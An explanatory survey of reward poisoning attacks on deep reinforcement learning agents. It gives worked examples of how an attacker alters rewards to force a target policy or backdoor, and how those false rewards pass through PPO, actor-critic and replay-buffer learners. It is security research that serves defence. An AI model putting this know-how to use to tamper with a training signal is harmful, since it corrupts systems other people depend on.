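# Reward poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

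## Reinforcement learning and the attacker who alters its rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In a reward poisoning attack, someone changes the rewards during training to alter the policy the agent learns, which is its rule for choosing actions. The attacker does not need to change the agent's code or its environment. Standard learning algorithms do not check whether rewards are genuine, so anyone who can change the rewards has some control over what the agent learns to do.

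### The environment and the agent

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

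CartPole, a standard practice problem, is a small example. The agent has to push a cart so that a pole hinged on it stays upright. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, and every step earns a reward of +1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so a perfect score is 500.

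A policy π gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode of CartPole has a return of about 99 from the start, and an episode that fails after 20 steps has a return of about 18. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the pole is tipping to the right, a push to the right has a positive advantage because it brings the cart back under the pole, while a push to the left has a negative advantage.

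When there are few states and actions, a learner can keep Q in a table with one cell for each state-action pair. CartPole's four numbers vary continuously, so no table can list every state. The designer can either divide the ranges into coarse intervals or use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to compute the policy or the Q function from the raw numbers.

### How deep learners update

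Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A network with parameters θ takes in the state and outputs action probabilities. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, plays one episode, computes the return that followed each action, and applies the update

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where η is a small step size and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The return sets the strength of the push, and a negative return reverses it. In CartPole every true return is positive, so the rule pushes up every action the agent tried and learns only from the differences in strength, which makes for noisy updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically V(sₜ), from the return. Actions that did better than expected then become more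 likely, and actions that did worse become less likely.

Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. A2C (advantage actor-critic) estimates the advantage after a single step as rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects a rollout, the batch of states, actions and rewards an agent gathers with its current policy before an update. It makes several passes over that batch and clips its objective, so that moving the policy far from the one that gathered the data brings no further improvement in the objective. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as motor torques. Its critic learns Q, and its actor outputs one definite action and shifts it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. TD3 extends DDPG by training two critics and using the lower estimate, adding noise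 to the action in the critic's training target, and updating the actor less often. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns a Q function but keeps a random policy and adds a bonus for randomness, so that the agent keeps exploring.

DQN (deep Q-network) uses one network, with no separate actor, to estimate Q(s, a) for every action. Training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. An older, frozen copy of the network supplies the Q-values in this target, because otherwise the target would shift with every update. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. DQN became famous for agents that outperformed humans at various Atari games.

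REINFORCE, A2C and PPO are on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy and can also learn from older data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that in practice the two kinds differ in how they store data. An on-policy learner empties its rollout buffer after every policy update, while an off-policy learner samples at random from a replay buffer and discards the oldest entries only when the buffer is full. An attacker's false reward is therefore discarded after the updates that use its rollout if the learner is on-policy, but a learner with a replay buffer may sample it many times.

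### One poisoned step

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, place the attacker between the environment and the agent. A training step then runs like this:

1. The agent, in state s, takes action a.
2. The environment moves to state s′ and produces the true reward r.
3. The attacker sees s, a, s′ and r, chooses a number Δ, and passes on r + Δ.
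4. The agent receives s′ and r + Δ, and the learning algorithm updates on them.

The dynamics do not change, so a push to the left still moves the cart exactly as before. In software, steps 2 and 4 are very close together. The example code in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gets the new observation and the reward from a single function call, and one extra line after that call would be enough for the attack.

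Suppose a tabular learner has divided CartPole's states into cells, and in one cell it estimates Q at 10 for pushing right and 9.9 for pushing left. It pushes right, earns the true reward of 1, and lands in a cell whose best estimate is also 10. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the updated estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 9.9) = 10.09, which strengthens the learner's preference for pushing right. If the attacker subtracts 3 from the reward, the learner receives −2 and the update gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2 + 9.9) = 9.79. That is below 9.9, so the learner now prefers to push left in this cell. The damage spreads because the learner uses the lowered estimate to compute targets for neighbouring cells, and because pushing left more often changes the data it collects.

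Real reward channels can be much easier to reach than the internals of a training program. Recommender systems often count clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, describe an adversary who changes only the reward r, by faking a click on a recommended item or blocking a real click before it registers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that uses the mood of a user's reply as its reward, so a hostile user can punish a friendly greeting by answering it angrily. They also cite Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release, though Tay is a better example of malicious feedback in general than of a tampered reward signal.

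The attacker can act at only some steps. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), the victim is a SAC agent that controls a wireless system. The attacker only subtracts from the reward, by a bounded amount, on a random fraction of the steps at which the agent's critics disagree. It never changes an observation or an action.

### What reward poisoning is not

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists five possible targets for an adversary: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. It also separates attacks during training from attacks during use. Much of the better-known work concerns the second kind, called test-time attacks, in which the policy is fixed and the attacker feeds it misleading inputs, such as a video-game frame with a few slightly altered pixels, so that it picks a bad action.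 The policy behaves as before once the altered inputs are removed. Reward poisoning changes the policy itself during training, so the agent will go on misbehaving on clean inputs after the attacker has left.

Reward hacking occurs when the designer writes a reward function that fails to capture what they wanted, and the agent finds a way to score highly on it. No attacker is involved. In reward poisoning, the function may be flawless, but an attacker changes the rewards before the agent trains on them. The two can look alike from outside because the agent competently maximises the wrong thing in both cases. A better reward function fixes reward hacking but does not protect against an attacker who overwrites the function's output.

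Reward shaping is the legitimate technique closest to reward poisoning, because it also alters the agent's rewards. A designer adds a term F to the reward to speed up learning, often because the true reward arrives too rarely to guide the agent. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that, given extra reward for touching the ball, might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping does not change the best policy if F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that scores states and is zero where the episode ends. Added up along an episode with discounting, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect because s₀ is the starting state.

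The same result restricts an attacker. An attacker whose changes all have this form may speed up or slow down training, but will not make a different policy optimal. Zhang and colleagues note that their mathematics applies equally to a benevolent teacher, who designs rewards to help an agent learn the right policy quickly rather than to serve an attacker's goal.

### Goals and knowledge

A targeted attack tries to make the agent learn a policy chosen by the attacker, called the target policy and written π†. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent should always walk right along a corridor of five states to reach a goal at the right-hand end, but the attacker wants it to walk left into the wall whenever it is in the left-most state. Their definition allows a partial target policy, which specifies the agent's behaviour in a few states and leaves it free in all the others. Sun and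 colleagues treat "policy teaching" as another name for targeted poisoning. The term covers steering a learner to a target policy by altering either its rewards or its environment, whether the intent is friendly or hostile. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an unsafe target policy may still score well on the agent's own metric, which makes it harder to detect. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning in which the trained agent shows the target behaviour only when a chosen pattern appears in its observation.

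An untargeted attack aims only to lower the learner's true return. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies attackers who want even the best policy the agent finds during training to perform as badly as possible in the real environment. In CartPole, such a policy drops the pole early. Sun and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack is usually harder than a targeted one for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the environment, who must first discover what bad behaviour looks like there and then lead the agent to it. Their argument is weaker for an attacker who will settle for a poor policy rather than the worst possible one, because that attacker has less to discover.

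The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as its goal, but papers use the same terms for different amounts of knowledge. Broadly, a white-box attacker sees the learner's parameters and a black-box attacker does not, while an omniscient attacker also knows the environment's dynamics and rewards. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot see the learner's parameters but, as Xu and colleagues object, still needs to know its update rule. The attackers in Xu and colleagues' work, and later in Xu and Singh's, do not know the learning algorithm either. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the environment, and its attack works on a broad class of learners without access to their internals.

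| Term, and who uses it | Environment's dynamics and rewards | Learning algorithm | Learner's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White-box", Zhang and colleagues | known | known | known |
| "Omniscient", Sun and colleagues | known | known | known |
| "White-box", Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | known |
| "Black-box", Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | unknown |
| "Black-box", Xu and colleagues; Xu and Singh | unknown | unknown | unknown |
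| "White-box", Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | known | not needed | not needed |

The strongest guarantees are near the top of the table. For a Q-learning agent in a small, fully known environment, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who may change each reward by a large enough amount can force the target policy on all but a finite number of rounds. The attacker has no such guarantee against deep learners. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes many of the earlier attacks as white-box, and says it remains unknown how to scale them to environments that require neural networks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also prove that in some environments an attacker cannot impose a given target policy by changing the rewards only a little, even when the learner has no special defences.

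The open question is whether attacks proven to work on tabular agents also work on neural policies and, if so, how much of the reward signal the attacker must change and how often the agent learns the intended behaviour.

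## Why attacks designed for tables do not carry over directly to neural policies

Zhang and colleagues use a corridor small enough to work out exactly what reward poisoning can do. The attacker wants the agent to move left into the wall in the left-most square and right everywhere else. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and takes a random action 10% of the time.

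### Two thresholds and two attacks

The attack's success depends on what the agent does in the leftmost square. Under the true rewards, going right from there is worth 0.385, and bumping into the wall once before going right is worth 0.247. The attacker has to reverse this gap of about 0.1385.

Let B be the step bound, the largest change the attacker may make to any single reward. Adding B at every step raises a Q-value by B + γB + γ²B + …, which is B/(1 − γ), or 10B here. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner's table ends up within that distance of the true Q-values, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can therefore raise one action's Q-value by at most 10B and lower the other's by at most 10B. If 20B is less than 0.1385, the order of the two actions cannot change. The lower threshold is therefore B = 0.0069, below which the attack must fail and the agent eventually learns to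 walk right.

Above B = 0.132 a fixed attack works. "Fixed" means that the change depends on what the agent does and not on what it has learned so far. The attacker first writes down the Q-table it would like the agent to have, Q′, by taking the true one, raising every target action by B/(1 + γ) and lowering every other action by the same amount. It then works backwards to the rewards that would make this table correct:

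R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[max Q′(s′, ·)]

With B = 0.2, stepping right from the left-most square gives a reward of −0.3 instead of −0.1, and bumping into the wall gives 0.035 instead of −0.1. The agent's values for that square settle at 0.352 for left and 0.280 for right, so it walks into the wall. In effect, the agent learns correctly in a slightly different environment, and later black-box attacks reuse this idea.

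The fixed attack is slow. In 1,000 trials at B = 0.2, the agent's table differed from the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 rounds. The attacker can teach the agent about the left-most square only when the agent is in it, and the agent starts at the other end. An agent that has settled on walking right moves left only 5% of the time, so it takes about 8,000 steps on average to first reach the wall, as calculated with the recursion in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. This wait grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

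The adaptive attack avoids the wait by reading the learner's Q-table at every step. If the agent takes an action the attacker wants, the attack adds just enough reward to give that action the highest value in its state after the update. Otherwise, it subtracts just enough to keep the action from ranking highest. The attack handles one target state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the agent's starting point, and rewards moves toward that state until the agent reaches it. It uses this order because an agent that had already learned to go right in the second square could no longer pass through it to reach the wall.

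At B = 1.0, the adaptive attack left the agent off target for about 30 rounds out of 100,000. Comparing this with 9,430 overstates the attack's advantage, because its step bound was five times larger. Adaptive attacks do have an advantage when B is large, since fixed attacks gained little from a larger bound, but at B = 0.1 they did no better than fixed ones. Success is certain at B = 0.132, but attacks can also succeed below that level, since every attack Zhang and colleagues tried still worked at 0.1.

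Both attacks need a complete model of the environment and a list of every state. The adaptive attack also needs the learner's current Q-table and its learning rate. The guarantees assume that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. Under these assumptions, the theory applies to much more than the corridor example. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) derives upper and lower bounds on the attack cost of altering rewards or transitions, and finds that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions.

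### What the attacker loses when the learner is a network

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset can read all of it before changing anything. A learner that trains online produces its data as it goes, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, the attacker can alter only the current rollout, although the best alteration depends on future ones. The attacker in the corridor has the same problem in principle, but can solve it by calculation, using the model of the environment and the true Q-values, which already account for what follows each action. Without those, an attacker has to guess at the future or ignore it. Sun and colleagues' algorithm chooses the change that does the most damage at the very next update.

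An attack that ignores the future can backfire, because the agent's policy determines what data it sees next. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-state task in which the attacker wants to lower the agent's total reward. In state s₁, action a₁ gives less reward than action a₀, so an attacker who looks only at immediate rewards will steer the agent toward a₁. But a₁ starts a path that ends in s₁₀, where the reward is much higher. As an invented example, suppose the reward is 1 for a₀, 0 for a₁, 20 at s₁₀ and 0 everywhere else. The attacker has then used part of its budget to raise the agent's true return from 1 to 20. The agent also now collects data along the better path, and later unpoisoned updates will reinforce that path.

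Something like this may happen in practice. When Sun and colleagues altered the rewards of randomly chosen rollouts in random directions, the poison often did little harm, and in one test it helped the learner. They attribute this to the environment's uncertainty, but did not isolate the cause. An attacker with a target policy at least knows which action it wants in s₁, but it still has to get the agent into the states where the target policy matters.

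In tabular settings, an attacker can be effective without knowing the environment's dynamics in advance. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack called U2 that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm, and proves that it comes close to the best white-box attack. This is possible because the attacker faces a sequence of learners rather than just one, and each learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as it trains. Some tabular algorithms have been proven to have this property. Xu and colleagues have to assume something similar for deep learners, because the theory of these algorithms is still too limited to prove it.

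*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a related attack that changes the agent's actions instead of its rewards. The black-box version performs nearly as well as the white-box version. The paper expresses confidence that the idea will carry over to learners that approximate their values, but here too the proofs cover only learners that store their values in tables.

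The fixed attack needs one entry in Q′ for every state-action pair, so it cannot be calculated when there are too many states to list. Dividing each of the four numbers that describe a CartPole state into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, which is manageable. A standard Atari agent receives greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, and the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. Most of them never occur in a game, but the attacker has no list of the ones that do. Xu and colleagues note that as the number of states and actions grows, the tabular attack problem becomes harder and the gap between the best attack and the one found widens. Some tabular attacks already need at least as much computation as the learner they attack.

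The adaptive attack also relies on repeated visits to a state to change what the agent learns there, but an agent with continuous observations may never see exactly the same state twice.

### A change in one place moves behaviour elsewhere

Each update to a tabular learner changes one cell of its table. The adaptive attack depends on this, because the learner must keep the action it was taught in one state while the attack targets the next. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update on a few transitions can change its behaviour in any state.

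Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes an agent's preferred action. In a common variant of DQN trained on 15 Atari games, an update on 32 transitions changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. For a much larger agent with recurrent memory and batches of 2,560 transitions, the figure was about 6%. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. By contrast, exact value iteration, which uses a table and the full model, made a total of 0.09 changes per state over its whole run on the small game Catch.

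The network seems to be the main cause of the churn. The churn hardly fell when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data distribution or replaced the moving training targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function of fixed features instead of the whole network.

These agents were not under attack, so the numbers do not measure how far an attacker can control the spillover. Much of the churn is also harmless. An agent playing Pong at a steady, near-perfect level still changed its preferred action in about 5% of states per update. But an attacker cannot rely on behaviour it has already induced in some states to persist while it targets others. The spillover could also help the attacker, since a poisoned reward in one state may spread the target behaviour to states the attacker never touched.

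The measurements come from value-based agents. Schaul and colleagues report only one preliminary result on actor-critic methods, which suggests that churn is also high in some of them. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn could compound in agents with both a value network and a policy network, because unintended changes in either one can cause further changes in the other.

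Even an attacker who relies on estimates instead of exact calculation therefore has to keep updating them. The same difficulty arises for defenders in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses attacks to train more robust agents. In a table, its method uses optimal policies under the worst attack. The deep version has to substitute an older copy of the current policy, estimate Q-values with another network from rollouts under many different attacks, and keep updating those estimates as the learner moves to new states.

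### First attempts to cross over

Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 instead of designing the attack by hand. The attacker observes the agent's latest transition and entire Q-table, then changes the reward within the per-step bound. Its penalty is the amount by which the Q-values of unwanted actions still exceed those of wanted ones, summed over the target states.

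TD3 on its own never achieved all the target actions in any of Zhang and colleagues' four experiments, which used corridors of 6 and 12 states and a 10 × 10 grid with two different target policies. The researchers suspect that TD3 explores poorly because the random noise it adds to its own actions rarely leads the victim into a few distant target states, so the attacker learns to control the victim only in states it visits often.

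TD3 did well when it started from the hand-built adaptive attack and learned corrections to it. On one of the grid targets, the combination forced the full target policy in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-built attack alone. In the five-state corridor at B = 1.0, the combination needed 13 steps. TD3 therefore improved on a tabular attack but could not replace one, and the victims in these tests were still tabular agents.

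It also needed a lot of training in advance. Each attacker trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or five million steps in total, against a copy of the victim that it could restart at will, while an attacker on a live system gets only one run.

An appendix to the same paper contains one test on a neural victim. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent on CartPole until it could balance the pole for the full 200 steps their version allowed, then had an untargeted TD3 attacker poison its rewards as training continued. For comparison, they ran a naive attacker that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. This turns CartPole's +1 per step into −0.1, so the agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. The agent's performance collapsed much faster under the TD3 attacker than under the naive one.

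The result is encouraging for an attacker, but it comes from what Zhang and colleagues call a relatively simple example and gives little evidence about the obstacles above. A DQN agent's internal state includes all its network parameters and everything in its replay buffer, which is too much for the attacker to take as input. To shrink it, Zhang and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last. The agent therefore learned only a linear function of fixed features, and Schaul and colleagues saw churn fall sharply in learners of that kind. The test also had no target policy, so it did not show whether the method could make a neural agent learn a specific behavior.

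### Linear MDPs, halfway between tables and networks

The learner with fixed features is a useful case to study. In a linear MDP, a function φ maps each state-action pair to a list of features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in those features, so the optimal Q function is too. The features can be anything, including the output of a neural network. A table is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

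Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether an attacker can impose a given target policy in such an environment. It searches for altered reward parameters that satisfy three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by some margin.
- The rewards for target actions stay exactly as they were.
- The parameters stay within a fixed size.

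The environment is attackable if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total amount of poisoning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is possible if and only if the largest achievable margin is positive. The total grows slowly because the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one ordinary no-regret learner resists every attack that keeps the total growing this slowly.

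Shared features can make the attack impossible. Suppose the target action in one single-step situation has features (1, 0) and a reward of 0.2, while the target action in another has features (0, 1) and a reward of 0.8. The first situation also has a non-target action with features (0.5, 0.5). Because rewards are linear in the features, its reward must be 0.5, halfway between the two target rewards. The attacker needs to lower it below 0.2, but cannot do so without changing a target reward that the second condition holds fixed. In a table, this third action would have its own entry, which the attacker could set to zero. Generalisation can therefore protect a learner, depending on the features, the target policy and the learning algorithm.

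The paper also states that its test reproduces Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold in the tabular case. The link is looser than this suggests, because their fixed attack raises the rewards of target actions, as it does for the bump into the wall, and the new test does not allow this.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried to extend the result to deep reinforcement learning using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which an environment looks linear. They applied it to three control tasks (Half-Cheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum) and to FrozenLake, a small grid game. They ran the test on the learned features and attacked learners for up to 20,000 episodes. The attack targets included making the cheetah run backwards and holding the pendulum at 90 degrees. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed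 as robust.

| Task | Classed as attackable: target behaviour appeared | Classed as robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

These figures support using the test to make predictions about learners that use the features it was run on, but they provide little evidence about deep agents in general. The same task came out attackable in some runs and robust in others, and the researchers got both results by repeatedly re-running CTRL, stopping it early and tuning its settings by hand. The result therefore applies to a particular set of learned features, not to Half-Cheetah in general, and some "robust" sets may just be poorly trained. The paper warns that no guarantee may hold for the original environment, although its conclusion refers to predicting attack success there.

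Some of the success criteria are also lenient. On FrozenLake, the attack counts as successful if the agent fails to reach its goal, but an agent that had learned nothing would also fail.

The victims were LSVI-UCB, which fits its Q-values by regression on the features, and CTRL-UCB, which builds on CTRL's own features. Neither is an ordinary DQN or PPO agent, which would change its features at every update, including the poisoned ones. A separate check on synthetic environments suggests that this difference matters. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the test's result, and noise in the rewards mostly mattered in borderline cases, but even a little noise in the features could often reverse the result.

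## How a changed reward moves a policy-gradient or actor-critic update

A false reward changes all of a policy network's shared parameters at once. For the simplest policy-gradient learner, a short formula gives the direction and size of that change. Sun and colleagues' attack, presented at ICLR in 2021, builds on this formula.

### One reward, many actions

Most implementations of REINFORCE drop the extra factor γᵗ from the rule given earlier, which leaves this estimate of the gradient for one episode:

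g = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

Collecting the terms by reward instead of by action gives the same sum in another order:

g = Σₜ rₜ × (∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + γ ∇ log π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) + γ² ∇ log π(aₜ₋₂ | sₜ₋₂) + …)

Each reward therefore weights the log-probability of the action it followed and of every earlier action. Suppose an attacker adds 2 to the third reward of an episode and γ is 0.99. The update then gives the third action an extra weight of 2, the second 1.98 and the first 1.96, and doesn't change the weights of later actions. These extra weights are the same whatever the true rewards were, because the formula is linear in the rewards. A false reward late in an episode affects the weights of more actions than an early one, although the effects partly cancel where the actions' gradients point in different directions.

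This example has one state and two actions, A and B. The policy's two parameters are the logits z_A and z_B, which a softmax turns into probabilities: P(A) = e^z_A / (e^z_A + e^z_B). Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The gradient of log P(A) is then +0.5 for z_A and −0.5 for z_B, and the gradient of log P(B) has the opposite signs. The learner takes four samples, two of each action, averages their gradients and uses a learning rate of 1.

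Suppose a softmax policy chooses actions A and B with equal probability, and a batch contains two samples of each. A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0. Each sample of A contributes +0.5 to the gradient for A's logit and each sample of B contributes nothing, so the batch average is +0.25. The average for B's logit is −0.25. With a step size of 1, the update raises P(A) from 0.50 to 0.62. If the attacker changes both of B's rewards to 2, each sample of B contributes −1 to the gradient for A's logit. Both averages then reverse sign, and the update lowers P(A) from 0.50 to 0.38.

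Sun and colleagues measure the poison in a rollout as the Euclidean length of the change in its rewards, divided by the square root of the number of rewards. Here that is √(2² + 2²)/√4, or about 1.41. This measure is the root-mean-square change per reward, and the poison power ε is the most that the attacker may use in one rollout. Raising B's rewards alone turns out to be a wasteful way to use it:

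| Rewards for A, A, B, B | Normalised change | P(A) after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| −0.41, −0.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.29 |

Swapping the two actions' rewards has the same effect as raising B's to 2 but requires a smaller perturbation. Lowering A's reward and raising B's by the full 1.41 each reduces P(A) to 0.29. A poisoning algorithm has to find similarly efficient changes when rollouts contain hundreds of rewards and the policy is a network instead of two logits.

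### Baselines and normalised advantages

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards does not remove the poison. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, whether the rewards are true or false, but it reduces sampling noise, which can help the attacker. Suppose the learner draws three samples of A, each with a reward of 1, and one of B, whose reward is again poisoned to 2. Without a baseline, A's total reward of 3 outweighs B's 2, and P(A) rises to 0.56 despite the poison. With a baseline of 1.5, the expected poisoned reward, each A counts as −0.5 and the B as +0.5, so P(A) falls to 0.38, as it did in the even sample.

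The level of the baseline matters too. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a learner on two actions with the same true rewards, 1 and 0, but fixed the baseline at −1. Both rewards then exceed the baseline, so the learner reinforces whichever action it tries. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse action. Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect until the baseline adjusts, so even a shift that favours neither action can do harm. Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so that they become very large for rarely chosen actions. They prove a convergence result for the plain gradient on the same problem, so the risk depends on the learner's update rule. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that this tendency to commit to an action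 may matter more than the variance that baselines are supposed to reduce.

Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, true rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 become 1, 1, −1, −1, and P(A) rises to 0.73. If the attacker raises B's rewards to 1.01, just above A's, the updates from the two actions nearly cancel without normalisation, and P(A) ends at 0.499. With normalisation, the learner trains on −1, −1, 1, 1, and P(A) drops to 0.27. Raising B's rewards to 2 or 200 would also give 0.27, so normalisation here caps the gain from huge rewards but gives a tiny lead the same effect as a large one.

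Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove that in the extreme case of two samples, the normalised values do not depend on the size of the gap between the scores. Their learner is an evolution strategy, which perturbs a model's parameters at random and compares the scores, but the arithmetic is the same. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem in PPO, where the differences between advantages shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, and normalisation amplifies the remaining noise into a large training signal. Neither paper involves an attacker, but their results imply that small false rewards could have the most effect on a normalising learner near the end of training, when its true advantages are close to zero.

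In a large batch, a single extreme advantage can erase the true differences between the others during normalisation. If one advantage among 80 is enormous, normalisation sets it to about 8.9 and the other 79 to about −0.11 each.

### What PPO's clipping limits

PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, not the reward or the advantage. The best-scoring version tested in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a sample's ratio has left this range in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

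In the example, B's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the gradient vanishes, so with small enough steps P(A) would stop near 0.40 whether B's false reward was 2 or 200. A larger step can pass this limit, because the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at the starting policy. A single step with a learning rate of 1 still takes P(A) to 0.38. The clipping range also moves with the policy. If each poisoned rollout raised B's probability by the full 20%, three in a row would take P(A) from 0.50 to 0.40, then 0.28, then 0.14.

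Clipping also allows PPO to make several passes over the same rollout, and a false reward affects every pass. On seven simulated robot tasks with unpoisoned rewards, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the policy change. Clipping therefore slows an attacker in much the same way as it limits ordinary bad updates, but it does not distinguish a poisoned advantage from a true one.

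### Learned critics and replay buffers

In an actor-critic learner a false reward enters twice, through the advantage estimate and through the critic's training target. How far back it reaches in the advantages depends on the estimator. PPO commonly uses generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as

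Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Changing one reward changes the advantage of an action l steps earlier by (γλ)ˡ times as much. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.54 for an action ten steps earlier if λ = 0.95, and 0.90 if λ = 1. If λ = 0, which gives the one-step estimate described earlier for A2C, the factor is zero, and the false reward can affect earlier actions only after the critic has learned it.

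A critic trained on poisoned rewards can also bias updates from later, clean rollouts. Errors in V(sₜ) don't change the update on average, because that term is only a baseline. Errors in V(sₜ₊₁) do bias it, because they credit an action for leading to a state whose value is wrong. Suppose actions A and B lead to equally good states, but false rewards have made the critic overrate the state after B by 1. In the first clean rollout after the attack, B's one-step advantage is still 0.99 too high, and some of this error remains until the critic relearns the state's value. The 2015 paper calls this sort of bias more pernicious than noise, because more data does not average it away. It also shows that the potential-based reward changes described earlier leave every action's advantage the same under any policy, so a critic that has fitted them cancels them out.

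Off-policy learners store the false reward and can reuse it. In the attack on a SAC agent in *When Critics Disagree*, the altered reward goes into a replay buffer that holds 20,000 transitions. After every step, the agent updates on 16 transitions drawn from this buffer. Once the buffer is full, each stored reward is used in about 16 updates on average, spread over the next 20,000 steps. SAC's actor shifts towards actions to which the critics assign high values, so a false reward affects the actor only by changing the critics' estimates. True rewards for similar actions in the same buffer counteract that change.

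Sun and colleagues also tested their attack on SAC and report a large fall in reward, but they gave the attacker the unusual ability to alter every mini-batch after the learner had drawn it, with ε = 0.6. An attacker who can only change a reward before it enters the buffer does not control when the learner uses it.

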